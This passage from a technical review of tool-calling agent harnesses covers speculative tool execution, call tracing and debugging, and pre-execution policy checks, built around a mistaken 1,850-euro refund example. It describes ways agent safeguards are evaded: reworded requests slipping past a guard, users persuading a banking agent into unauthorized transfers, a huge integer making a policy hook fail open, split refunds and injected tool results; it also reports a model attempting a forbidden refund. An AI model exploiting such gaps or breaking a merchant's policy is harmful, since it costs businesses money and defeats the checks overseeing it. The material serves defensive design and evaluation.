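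The studies in the top two rows use the same benchmark, with tools that take at least two seconds. The shares differ because the model's time differs. An average turn in Mitra and colleagues' test took about 40 seconds, nearly all of it spent generating text, while Bai and colleagues report 2 to 20 seconds of reasoning. A two-second tool call therefore takes up a smaller share of the time in Mitra and colleagues' test. The studies also used different hardware, which affects how long the same reasoning takes.

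When Mitra and colleagues ran SPORK in their own setup, it saved no time. All 155 tasks took 31,505 seconds without it and 31,675 seconds with the stronger of its two versions. Reasoning that continued after the result of an early call had arrived took up 38.9% of the total time, and the researchers saw a larger opportunity to save time there.

ETA cuts that reasoning short. It takes a new guess about every 50 tokens and stops the reasoning once three guesses in a row match the call already running, that call's result has arrived, and the model is very likely to call a tool. The model then writes its own call from the shortened reasoning. This made the agent 1.33 times as fast as with SPORK and didn't measurably reduce the share of correct actions, which was 52.7% compared with 50.7%. But 37 of the 155 tasks took longer, 9 of them at least twice as long.

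Other measurements of tool time disagree just as widely. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) attributes 71% to 98% of an agent's running time to the model, while *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that time spent outside the model dominated across ten applications. The model's share depends heavily on the kind of task. In *JS²* (2026), it was 99.87% when the tool only ran short programs, but 60.46% on one set of web searches. A faster graphics processor also lowered the model's share from 88% to 77% on one workload in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025).

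An average share can also hide a few very slow calls. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *AOSPEC* that 17% of the calls on Terminal-Bench took 97% of the tool time. Their method for running calls early saved 11.8% of the total time when the model took 20 milliseconds per token and 32.5% when it took 1 millisecond. They calculated these savings by replaying recorded runs at different speeds, so a live agent might save more or less.

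Faster models would also make a fixed delay for parsing and checking more noticeable. If model time in the illustrative task fell from 3 seconds to 0.3, the native calls would take 13 seconds, and the same 7.1 seconds for the parser and checks would add 55% instead of 18%. The parser and checks would also get faster if they ran on the faster models, but a person who approves calls would not.

### Early calls and inspection

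With speculative execution, a tool may finish before the model decides to use it, so the delay between decision and effect can be negative. A call that runs before it is final also runs before anything has inspected the final call. The harness could inspect the guess instead and confirm, for example, that the shop allows a refund of 18.50 euros on order 4471, but it couldn't confirm that the model will request that refund after it finishes reasoning.

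Wrong guesses are common. In Mitra and colleagues' tests, 31% to 39% of the calls that started early were not the ones the model ended up making, depending on the method. In 15% to 17% of cases, the model made no call. One early call looked up an order number that didn't exist, and the model later looked up the right one. The wrong lookup did no harm, but a refund to the wrong order would have. In another case, the guess was to transfer the customer to a human agent, five times in a row, but the model answered the customer instead.

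Running a guessed call early can do harm even when confidence in the guess is high. *SPECMEM* (2026) simulated streams of 400 calls in which 45% were unsafe to run early. Running every accepted guess led to 124 irreversible wrong calls. A confidence threshold reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it, because a guess based on the user's previous request can look very plausible after the user has moved on to a different order. Holding back every tool with a declared side effect eliminated the harm. This works only if the declarations are true, and MCP's tool labels aren't guaranteed to be.

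A better test is whether the harness can contain the effect. Chen and colleagues run guessed calls in a fork, a separate copy of the agent's environment. They accept the result only under this condition:

Valid = (guessed call = actual call) and (state when the fork started = current state)

If either part fails, the harness throws away the fork and everything the call did in it. The second part matters because the right call can give the wrong result if it started from old data. Calls with effects that the harness can't isolate aren't eligible. A change to a file can stay in a fork until the harness accepts it, but an email or a bank transfer takes effect outside the fork immediately.

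*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) allows two more kinds of early write. One is a write that ends in the same state when the harness repeats it with the correct values, such as overwriting a record under a fixed id. The other is a staged write, which the harness prepares but doesn't release until it knows the guess was right. The method rules out sending an email or charging a card early, however large the expected time saving.

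Reads are the simplest calls to run on a guess, because for most of them the worst result is wasted work. But a guessed web search sends its query to an outside company even if the model never ends up requesting it, and some lookups cost money. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes an agent in which a cheap model runs reads immediately and stops for a stronger model's judgement only before an action that changes something.

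A similar conflict arises when checks run at the same time as the agent. In OpenAI's software kit for building agents, checks on the user's message run alongside the model by default to reduce delay, so the agent may already have run tools when a check fails. Developers can make the agent wait for the check instead, and OpenAI recommends this when starting the agent early would be too costly or risky. Waiting makes sense for an agent that can issue refunds, for example.

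In the illustrative task, eight of the ten calls are reads. If the harness predicted all eight correctly and ran them early enough that they added no waiting time, the pipeline with a parser and a model check on the writes would take 39.1 seconds instead of 47.1, slightly less than the original native calls. Native calling could use the same method and finish in 32 seconds, so the parser and the checks would still add 7.1 seconds. The delay between drafting the refund and issuing it would be no shorter, because issue_refund has to wait for the final call and its inspection.

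## Finding the cause of a wrong call

Debuggability is how easily someone can find which step caused a wrong call, reproduce the failure and repair that step alone. Noticing that something went wrong is often much easier. A shop that refunds 1,850 euros instead of 18.50 will see the error in its accounts, but the accounts won't show whether to change the agent's prompt, the parser or the check.

Suppose the customer writes the amount with a decimal comma, as people do in much of Europe: "You charged me 18,50 euros twice for order 4471." The parser could convert the amount to cents, or the model could overlook the comma, and either fault could lead to the same wrong refund.

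| Record | Wrong unit | Misunderstood request |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Refund the duplicate charge of 18.50 euros on order 4471. | Refund the duplicate charge of 1850 euros on order 4471. |
| Call | issue_refund, order 4471, amount 1850 | issue_refund, order 4471, amount 1850 |
| Verdict | Allow | Allow |
| Result | 1,850 euros paid | 1,850 euros paid |

Only the draft differs between the two cases, so a developer who has it on record can see whether the fault lies in the parser or before it. If the record contains a native call but no draft, the two faults look the same, even if the harness also stored the customer's message. A comment beside the call that mentions 18.50 euros would be a useful clue, but the model may not have written one.

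### Which step counts as the cause

The parser introduced the error in the first column, but the inspection also let it through. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause by asking what would have happened otherwise. They replace one wrong action with a correct one, keep the earlier steps and let the later ones follow from the correction. If the task then succeeds, the error was decisive. When several errors meet this test, the earliest is the cause:

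t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ_t) = 0 }

Here τ is the original run, τ_t is the run with step t corrected, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The draft in the first column was already right, so the parsed call is the earliest step where a correction helps.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the point where failure becomes inevitable. If a later component was responsible for catching the mistake but missed it, they attribute the failure to that component. By their definition, the inspection caused the failure if the shop had made it responsible for comparing amounts. A developer needs both answers, because repairing only the parser would leave a check that lets the next wrong amount through.

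### What a useful record holds

A record of the refund could look like this:

```json
{
  "call_id": "c-2093",
  "input": "You charged me 18,50 euros twice for order 4471.",
  "draft": "Refund the duplicate charge of 18.50 euros on order 4471.",
  "call": { "name": "issue_refund",
            "arguments": { "order_id": "4471", "amount": 1850 } },
  "verdict": "allow",
  "reason": "schema valid; no rule on amounts",
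  "result": "1850.00 euros refunded",
  "versions": { "model": "m-2026-10", "drafting_prompt": 14,
                "parser_prompt": 7, "schema": 3, "rules": 5 }
}
```

The reason matters because "allow" alone doesn't show whether a rule checked the amount or no such rule existed. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) also calls for a diagnostic trace to include the decisions of automatic checks, along with each step's timing, status and responsible agent. The version numbers show which prompt or schema was in use, so a developer doesn't try to reproduce the fault with a newer one. Gupta (2026), in *AgentTrustCI*, recommends storing the versions of the agent's code, the prompt and model settings, the tool schema and the policy.

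A full record should contain everything the model received, including its standing instructions and earlier tool results. To measure how much this helps, Chen and colleagues had an agent search the records of 220 failed runs for the step that caused each failure. It named the right step in 30% of cases with the complete record, 19% without the inputs, and 17% without the inputs or the description of the system and its task.

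### What tracing standards store

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It divides a record into spans, each covering one operation, such as sending a request to a model or running a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields in a tool's span for the tool's name, the id of the call and the type of any error. It also defines fields for the arguments and the result, but developers have to opt in to recording them, as they do for prompts and model output. With the default settings, the trace would show that issue_refund ran without an error, but not how much it refunded.

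The standard fields for a tool's execution don't include a draft or a verdict. The closest standard field to a verdict may be the evaluation label in OpenTelemetry's *gen ai*, which can take values such as "pass" and "fail" but describes the quality of a model's response. A Microsoft tracing library adds a separate span for checks, with the target, the decision and the policy. Developers can also define their own fields, but other companies' tools may not recognise them.

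*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tests how much a limited record of a run helps to find the cause of an error. It uses 312 generated runs in which an agent updates a ticket, a document or an order. In 216 of them, one component selects a valid reference to the wrong item, and the mistake takes effect several steps later. As with the refund of 1,850 euros, the later steps correctly process a wrong value.

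Five language models detected nearly all the failures, whether they received the full trace or only the fields that Zhu and Pu matched to OpenTelemetry's conventions. With only those fields, the models found the step where the fault began in at most 0.5% of cases and almost always named the step where the damage appeared instead. Zhu and Pu selected the fields conservatively, so a company's own OpenTelemetry records may contain more. But the models did no better with another version of the traces that kept the tools' arguments.

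The reference that the component had selected was the most important information. When the researchers removed it from the full traces, all five models' scores fell to zero. The test's design partly explains this result, because the faulty runs come in pairs that look identical without the reference, so no model could be expected to get more than half of them right. The result is still a good reason to record intermediate choices, and a draft is one way to do so.

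Zhu and Pu also gave the models traces that fitted two different origins equally well, where the right answer was that the evidence was insufficient. Some models named an origin anyway:

| Model | Found the origin in the full trace | Named an origin on insufficient evidence | The same, when told to rule out alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
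| GPT-5.5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 33.8% | 100% | 100% |

The record of a native refund call for 1850 is similarly ambiguous. A developer who asks a model what went wrong may get a confident answer that the record can't support.

### Replaying one step at a time

Replaying a step means running it again on its recorded input. A developer can give the parser the stored draft and schema and check whether it returns 18.50. To test the inspection, they can check whether it denies the stored call for 1850. They need to run the drafting model several times on its full stored input, because its output can vary. They should run the tool only against a test copy of the payment system, since replaying the real refund could pay the customer again.

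A hosted model may also change between the failure and the replay, as Fan suspected had happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Storing the draft avoids part of this problem, because the developer can test the parser on it without getting the drafting model to reproduce it.

The split also makes it easier to fix parsing without affecting drafting. The developer can add to the parser's prompt that amounts are in euros, leave the drafting prompt unchanged, and test the new parser on stored drafts with known correct calls. With native calling, the developer would probably change the tool's description, which the model also uses to decide when to give a refund, so that decision would need testing again.

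Gupta's AgentTrustCI turns recorded runs into automatic tests that don't call a model. It checks whether the agent used permitted tools and arguments, whether certain details in its answer appear in the tool results, and whether it called the tools in an acceptable order. It gives a reason code for each rejection. For the refund, a test could list 18.5 as the only permitted amount, and the recorded call would fail with the code POLICY_PARAM_VALUE_INVALID.

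On 55 invented cases, the three checks together caught all 30 faults and wrongly rejected none of the 25 valid runs. Each check alone caught 10 faults, because Gupta designed every fault to be visible to only one check. The result shows that the checks work as designed, but it is weak evidence of how many real faults they would catch. Replaying old runs also can't show whether a new version of the agent behaves correctly, so a developer has to record and test new runs to find out.

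### Finding the wrong step in a long run

A refund call has only four steps to examine, but a whole task can contain dozens of calls. Zhang and colleagues' Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the agent and step responsible, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

GPT-4o did badly at the same task. Of three methods, the best at identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time. The best at identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with an average of about 12% for choosing a step at random. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on steps was close to zero.

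Later methods do better but are still far from reliable. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on 126 of the Who&When failures and found accuracies from 5% to 45%, with random choice at 12%. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a method that analyses a trace in stages identified the type of failure in 42% to 46% of cases, against 18% to 21% for a model that judged the raw trace in one pass. Chen and colleagues raised accuracy at finding the faulty step from 30% to 33% by letting an agent rerun parts of the failed task to test possible causes.

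Such figures can also reflect where failures tend to occur. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) includes a set of retail tasks on which always naming the last step is right 96% of the time, so a method could score well there without reading the trace.

None of these studies compares agents that draft their calls with agents that use native calling, so they don't show that drafts make failures easier to find. Drafts can still help once a developer has found the wrong call, because comparing its arguments with the draft shows whether the parser changed them. Ordinary code can often make this comparison. If the draft was already wrong, the developer still has to search the earlier steps, where these methods often fail.

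### When a trace looks reasonable

People can also miss errors in a trace. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, one participant trusted a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart contained only two. An agent's account of a result may be wrong, so a refund record should store what the payment system returned.

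In the second study, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. They caught 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the process and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the displays, so the comparison is rough.

The third study tested a new display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the trace. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% compared with 73%. But participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

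With so few participants, these differences are uncertain, and the time saving could be due to chance. The higher false confidence is still a reason for caution with drafts. A draft such as "Refund the duplicate charge of 18.50 euros on order 4471" is quick to read and sounds sensible, which may discourage a reviewer from checking whether the customer was charged twice.

### What a draft explains

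A draft that the parser depends on shows which call the model specified, but not why. If the draft adds "because the customer paid twice", that reason may be true without having affected the model's decision.

Experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues support this doubt. When the researchers imposed a decision on a model, its reasoning often adapted to that decision. They didn't test drafts, but a model that can justify an imposed decision in its reasoning can presumably do the same in a draft.

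Agreement between a model's text and its action is weaker evidence of the action's cause than it seems. The models in Wang's poker experiment usually did what they had just written, but a model can do that consistently and still give the wrong reason for its action.

The link between draft and call is weaker if the parser also receives the conversation, as the Factored Agents parsers did in training. A developer can test this by changing an amount from 18.50 to 8.50 in a stored draft and running the parser again. If the call still contains 18.50, the amount came from somewhere other than the draft.

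To test the stated reason, the developer has to change the drafting model's input. They could remove the second charge from the order record and run the model several times. If the model still drafts a refund for a duplicate charge, the record of that charge probably didn't lead to the refund. This takes more work than reading the draft but gives much better evidence of the cause.

### More parts and fuller logs

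Splitting a tool call into steps can make errors easier to trace, but it can also produce more errors because each step can fail. If a model drafts 98% of calls correctly and the parser converts 99% of those correctly, about 97% of the final calls are right.

Each part also needs its own upkeep. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with four roles. A planner divides up the task, a router writes each request in plain language, a wrapper around each tool turns the request into arguments and runs the tool, and a verifier judges the result. The same model fills all four roles with different prompts, so replacing the model means testing every role again. Because the wrapper parses the request and runs the tool in one operation, the record could contain the request and the result but omit the arguments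 unless a developer adds logging inside the wrapper.

Fuller logs contain more private data. The refund record repeats the customer's order number in the message, the draft and the call. OpenTelemetry warns that prompts, arguments and results may contain sensitive information. For production systems that handle such data, it recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and keeping only a reference in the trace.

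Deleting the content would remove most of the record's value for debugging. When Zhu and Pu replaced it with a placeholder, their five models found the origin of at most 0.5% of the synthetic faults. On 218 failures from Chen and colleagues' benchmark, accuracy fell to zero, from between 10% and 24%. Replacing names and order numbers with consistent codes while keeping the amounts might preserve more of that value, but their experiment didn't include partial redaction.

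### Debuggability and immediacy

Recording a call adds little delay, because saving a few lines of text takes far less time than running a model. Most of the delay comes from the separate parser and any model that checks the call. Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong call would do and how often the same fault could recur.

For quick, low-risk reads, native calls with a full record are usually enough. If the agent looks up the wrong order, it can look again, and a separate draft would slow down every lookup to help explain a few harmless mistakes. The harness should still store the read results, because a wrong refund may have started with a wrong amount in an order record.

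The case for drafts is stronger when writes are frequent. Suppose the shop makes 500 small refunds a day and the parser mishandles 1% of them. Each mistake may cost little, but the shop will make five a day until someone finds the cause. With the drafts on record, a developer can search for every call whose amount differs from its draft, repair the parser and correct the affected refunds. This is worth adding a fraction of a second to each call. But preventing wrong refunds is better than being able to explain them, so the shop should probably prefer native calling if it makes clearly fewer errors with the same model.

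Finding the cause of an irreversible mistake, such as a large bank transfer sent in error, can only prevent the next one, so the time is better spent inspecting the call before it runs. A draft is useful here mainly as something to compare the call with. The harness should also save the input, draft, call and verdict before it sends the transfer. If the connection fails, the shop has a record of what it tried to send and can ask the bank whether the money moved before anyone tries again.

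## Checking a call against written rules

A rule check should read the structured call, because that is what the harness runs. In the running example, the draft gives a refund of 18.50 euros but the call gives 1,850, so a check that read only the draft would let the wrong amount through. The draft can be evidence of the intended request, but the verdict must apply to the final tool name and arguments. If the harness changes the call after the check, it must check the call again.

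Rules that match the wording of a request have a similar weakness, because an attacker can reword the request. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes CUGA, an IBM agent with a guard that stops forbidden requests before the agent plans anything. In the paper's demonstration, the guard blocks a request to delete every contact in a customer database. A simulated attacker then rewords a harmful request and gets past the guard. The agent writes code to drop a database, but a second check, which looks for tool calls in the code, pauses it. This was a staged demonstration rather than a test, but it shows that the second check is harder to avoid because rewording the request doesn't change which tool the code calls.

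### The decision function and the 50-euro rule

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness that puts every proposed call through a decision function:

D(tool, arguments, state, policy) → {allow, ask, deny}

The state is what the harness knows apart from the call, such as earlier tool results or whether the agent is in a read-only mode. The policy is the set of rules. Each rule has a condition on the tool's name, one on the arguments and one on the state, and its verdict applies if all three hold. A first rule for the shop could be:

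```text
tool:       issue_refund
arguments:  amount > 50
state:      any
verdict:    ask
```

Here is what the rule does with four refunds:

| Amount in the call | Amount the shop owes | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.50 | 18.50 | Allow | The customer gets the right refund |
| 1850 | 18.50 | Ask | A person can stop the refund |
| 45 | 18.50 | Allow | The customer gets 26.50 euros too much |
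| 80 | 80 | Ask | The right refund waits for a person |

The rule stops the 1,850-euro refund whatever caused the error. It misses the incorrect 45-euro refund because it limits the amount without checking whether it is right. A lower limit would catch more mistakes but hold up more legitimate refunds.

A better rule would use the state. The harness could look up the payments for order 4471 and deny any refund that doesn't match a duplicate charge. That would stop both wrong amounts, and the model couldn't influence the result because the figures come from the payment records. By contrast, one of Jin and colleagues' examples lets an agent send a customer a reply if the call's "confidence" argument is at least 0.9. The model supplies that number, so a confidently wrong model passes the check.

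The order of the rules also matters. Agentao first denies anything on a fixed list of unsafe actions, then any write in read-only mode, then anything forbidden for the current run. It then checks the developer's own rules in order, and the first match decides. If an earlier rule allows all calls to issue_refund, the 50-euro rule never applies. If no rule matches, Agentao requests confirmation for tools marked as needing it and allows the rest.

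An ask verdict also needs someone to answer it. For jobs that run unattended, Jin and colleagues have the developer decide in advance what the agent may do, and the job fails visibly if it can't finish. Their paper describes a clear design but doesn't measure how well it works.

### Where the check can sit

A check can run in several places, and each has different information:

| Place | Information available | Main gap |
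|---|---|---|
| In the harness, just before execution | The call, the draft and the conversation | Calls from programs that don't use this harness |
| In a proxy in front of the tools | The calls of every agent behind the proxy | The draft and the conversation, and calls that take another route |
| At the tool's own server | Every call to that tool, and the tool's own records | What the customer asked for |
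| In a scan of generated code | The tools that a program names, before it starts | Arguments that the program computes as it runs |

Checks in different places can be combined. The shop's harness could apply the 50-euro rule while the payment service refuses any refund larger than the original payment, no matter which program requests it.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a check that the harness runs before every tool call. A function called a blocking hook sends the call to a policy service and waits for its decision. The service compares the call with a signed list of the actions the agent may take and their limits. If the service is unavailable, the hook denies the call, which is known as failing closed.

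One ready-made policy denies a refund if the amount exceeds the agent's limit, the currency isn't supported or the reason isn't on a list. The policy requires all three values, but issue_refund supplies only the amount, so the harness would have to add the currency and a reason. A matching rule can only deny. The design also includes an "ask" verdict, but it depends on a single setting for the agent, and the published software doesn't implement it. A shop would need its own code for the 50-euro rule.

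Uchibeke tested the hook in a public contest where people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorized transfers. Of 788 attempts under a permissive policy, 74.6% succeeded, while none of the 879 attempts under a restrictive policy did, although the company offered a prize of 5,000 dollars. This is good evidence that persuading the model doesn't get a call past the hook, but poor evidence that rules can separate good transfers from bad ones. The restrictive policy gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of 0 dollars, so it would have blocked every honest transfer too, and the contest didn't include any honest transfers. The participants also chose which version to attack, and Uchibeke founded the company that makes the product.

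After the agent writes a program, CUGA searches the code for tools that need approval and pauses if it finds one. With CUGA's whole policy system switched on, success rates on two sets of business tasks rose by 15 to 38 percentage points. But the five policies that Shlomov and colleagues tested in more detail cover only which tools the agent should use and how, not which ones need approval, so the gains don't measure how many harmful calls the scan would stop. And because some amounts aren't known until the script runs, the harness still has to apply the 50-euro rule to each call as the script makes it.

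### Testing one policy at four interception points

A company with several agents may need to enforce the same policy in several places. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested whether a policy gives the same verdicts in each. Shaw's own system, Oathpost, can intercept calls in a wrapper around each tool inside the agent's program, in a gateway for MCP tools, in a network proxy, and in a hook that a coding agent runs before each call. All four send the call to the same policy service. The test used 1,540 cases, with the wrapper as the baseline.

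In all 1,865 comparisons where another interception point could carry the case, its decision, reasons and record matched the wrapper's. The exceptions were five cases in which the coding agent's hook made no decision. Each contained a whole number of at least 2^53, about 9 quadrillion. The hook used a JSON library that rejects such numbers, handled the error as if the input were too long, and did not check the case against the policy.

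If the session was set to fail closed, the hook refused the call. By default it failed open, so the hook returned no verdict and left the call to the coding agent's own permission checks. With issue_refund, where the amount is the only number, the largest refunds would escape the 50-euro rule. A payment service would presumably reject a refund of 9 quadrillion euros, but on tools that accept extra arguments, an agent could get any call past the policy by adding one huge number.

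Many of the 1,540 cases couldn't be compared, because the gateway couldn't carry 1,195 of them, the hook 1,188 and the network proxy 367. Most of the gap for the gateway and the hook came from Shaw's test setup, so it is weak evidence about the products themselves. But it points to a real problem, because if a rule restricts where a call may go and the call arrives without a destination, Oathpost marks the rule as not applicable and allows the call. A 50-euro rule that worked this way would allow any refund whose amount arrived under another name, such as "value". A developer should therefore test each rule with a call it ought to stop, at every place where the rule is supposed to work.

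Such a test needs to check what the policy service received as well as its verdicts. Shaw deliberately removed the arguments from some calls before they reached the service. In 97 of 217 cases the decision stayed the same, and only comparing the original call with what the service received revealed the loss. For the refund rule, a test should confirm that the amount arrived.

The median delay on a laptop, including the time to save a record, ranged from 40 milliseconds for the wrapper to 92 for the gateway. Even the gateway adds less than a second to a task with ten calls. These results come from one system tested by its own developer, and other products may agree more or less closely across places.

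### Rules over sequences of calls

Some rules depend on what happened earlier. "Verify identity before refunding" can't be checked from the refund call alone, because the same call is right after verification and wrong without it. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C to enforce such rules. In a simplified form of their notation, the shop's rule would be:

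```text
before(issue_refund(order_id),
       u: find_user_id_by_email(email),
       output(u) == owner(order_id))
```

Before any refund, the agent must look up the customer by email, and the customer it finds must own the order. Agent-C keeps a list of all calls and their results. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C adds it to the list, translates the list and the rules into logical formulas, and uses a solver to determine whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. A refund without a lookup fails at once because no later call can put a lookup before it. If a rule requires a confirmation email after each refund, Agent-C allows the refund, but the agent must send the email before it can finish properly.

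If a call fails the check, the model has to generate another. With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back to the start of the tool's name and continue from there. Commercial services don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of *τ-bench*. They also tested it on 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which a user tries to make the agent break the rules. Each cell gives the result without Agent-C, then with it.

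| Model and tasks | Runs that followed the rules | Tasks completed within the rules | Harm in the attack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 29.4% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% | 11.8% → 0% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 3.9% → 0% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% | 2.0% → 0% |

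The perfect scores are not very surprising, because Agent-C never releases a call that breaks its rules, and the researchers wrote those rules from the same company policies that the agents had to follow. The scores show that the enforcement works when the rules are correct.

The middle column is more informative, because strict rules could easily have stopped agents from finishing legitimate tasks. Instead, the share of tasks completed within the rules rose slightly. Part of that rise may come from tasks that the agents previously completed by breaking a rule, which didn't count. The paper doesn't report how many legitimate calls Agent-C rejected. It does report that ordinary tasks took one open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, 44% longer than without any checks.

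In one of the attack tasks, a customer wants a refund sent to a PayPal account instead of the original payment method, which company policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund, although its instructions included the policy. With Agent-C, which compared the payment method with the order record, the agent refused and passed the customer to a person.

A rule that one step must come before another can only confirm that the earlier step took place. In the example, the lookup by email proves that the customer typed the order owner's email address. Anyone who knows that address could do the same, so the rule is only as strong as the identity check it requires.

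A record of earlier calls also lets a rule limit totals, which the 50-euro rule can't do. Uchibeke's system checks each call separately, so it has the same gap, though a draft of the next version adds running totals. Oathpost can limit the number of calls per minute, which slows a series of small refunds but doesn't cap their total. For the shop, the most direct rule is that refunds on an order can't total more than the customer paid.

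### Policies that a model writes for each task

Fixed rules suit a support agent whose tasks are similar, but they suit a general assistant less well, because sending money may be required in one task and theft in another. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a new policy for each task, which ordinary code then enforces on every call. The model normally sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so an attacker can't use emails, web pages or other tool results to change the policy. The exception is a request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", where the system has to read the list before it can write the rest of the policy.

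For a request to refund the duplicate charge on order 4471, the policy could look like this in Sapien's notation:

```text
get_charges(order_id="4471")@charges
  . issue_refund(order_id="4471", amount=PREDICATE(charged_twice))

def charged_twice(amount):
    amounts = [c["amount"] for c in charges.result]
    return amounts.count(amount) >= 2
```

The dot means "then", and `@charges` stores the result of the first call. The agent must look up the payments and may then make one refund, for an amount that appears at least twice among them. This policy stops the 1,850-euro refund, the 45-euro refund and any series of small refunds.

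Tiffany and colleagues compared Sapien with a simpler method in which a model lists the tools allowed for each task. They calculated block rates for the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the agent, by checking whether the policy would permit any series of calls that achieves the attacker's goal.

| Tasks | Attacks | Blocked by a list of allowed tools | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
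| AgentDojo (short tasks), four models | 949 | 83% to 87% | 93% to 95% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks), Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32% | 65% |

The list does badly on Toolathlon because those attacks misuse tools that the task needs. For example, an agent that must summarize job interviews in a file needs permission to write that file, and the attacker only wants the agent to change a rejection into a recommendation to hire. Sapien also limits the arguments and the order of calls but still permits about a third of these attacks.

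Like the other systems, Sapien has no measured false-block rate, but its results come closest to one. On AgentDojo, it completed 1 to 5 fewer of the 97 tasks than an agent without a policy, depending on the model. Across 388 runs without an attack, it denied 54 calls. Some of those calls may have been the agent's mistakes, so 54 is an upper limit on the number of false blocks. The denials affected 20 runs, 11 of which failed. In one kind of error, the policy required the name from the user's request, "London Luxury Hotel", but the database had "London Luxury".

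Denials were more frequent on the long tasks, at about two per task, but the agent got past 84% of them within one retry. On AgentDojo, the figure was 31%, counting only denials that were eventually followed by an allowed call. The researchers explain that most AgentDojo denials blocked the one write the task required, so the agent had no other way to complete it. A refund is also the one write its task requires, so a small error in a generated policy could easily block it.

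Writing the policy also took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model, while each check against an ordinary condition took less than a millisecond. A minute's wait is hard to justify for a refund of 18.50 euros. Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusing policy templates for similar tasks, which would suit a shop that repeatedly handles the same few requests.

A more basic reason for the shop not to rely on this method alone is that Sapien treats the user's request as legitimate and doesn't check whether the user is entitled to what they ask for. That makes sense for a personal assistant, whose user owns the account. But a shop's customer may be lying, and a policy written from "refund my order to this other card" could permit that refund. The shop's rules therefore have to take precedence over any policy generated from a customer's message.

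### Changing the arguments

A rule can also change a call and let it run. In Oathpost, for example, the policy service can instruct the interception point to remove an access key from the arguments before sending the call. This is useful when the change only removes something the tool doesn't need.

Rewriting a call is a bad way to enforce a limit on a payment. If a rule reduced every refund above 50 euros to 50, the call for 1850 would become a valid refund of 50 euros, which is neither what the customer is owed nor what the model requested. Denying the call or asking a person would reveal the error. Where rewriting is appropriate, the harness should check the new call, record both versions and tell the agent what changed. Otherwise the agent may tell the customer about a call that never ran.

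Rewrites also need their own tests. Oathpost evaluates each call with two separate programs and makes no decision if their results differ on which rules failed, but it doesn't compare their rewrites. Seven of the small faults Shaw introduced into the programs changed only a rewrite, so the live check would have missed them.

### What the agent learns from a denial

After a denial, the harness has to return some result, since strict tool-calling interfaces expect one for every call. The systems differ in how much they reveal. Agentao tells the model not to attempt the same action by other means. Uchibeke's hook returns a reason code, such as one for an exceeded limit, and a short explanation. Sapien names the argument that failed and includes the code of the condition. For the refund, a useful message would be:

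> Denied: 1850 does not match a duplicate charge on order 4471. Correct the amount or pass the case to a person. Do not use another tool to make this payment.

Details help an honest agent correct itself, but they can help a manipulated one evade the rule. An agent told of a 50-euro limit could split a refund into smaller ones. Hiding the limit is a weak defence, because an agent can find it by trial and error. A limit on the total refunded works even if the agent has been told about it. Tiffany and colleagues took this approach in their evaluation, where the simulated attacker could read the whole policy.

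In a pipeline with a separate parser, the harness also has to choose which model receives the message. The draft for order 4471 was right, so if the harness sends the message to the drafting model, that model may write the same sentence again and the parser may repeat its mistake. The harness should first compare the draft with the call and, if the amounts differ, send the message to the parser.

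Retries also need a limit. On the long tasks, agents restricted to a list of tools sometimes kept requesting a missing one until they reached a cap of 200 retries.

### What written rules miss

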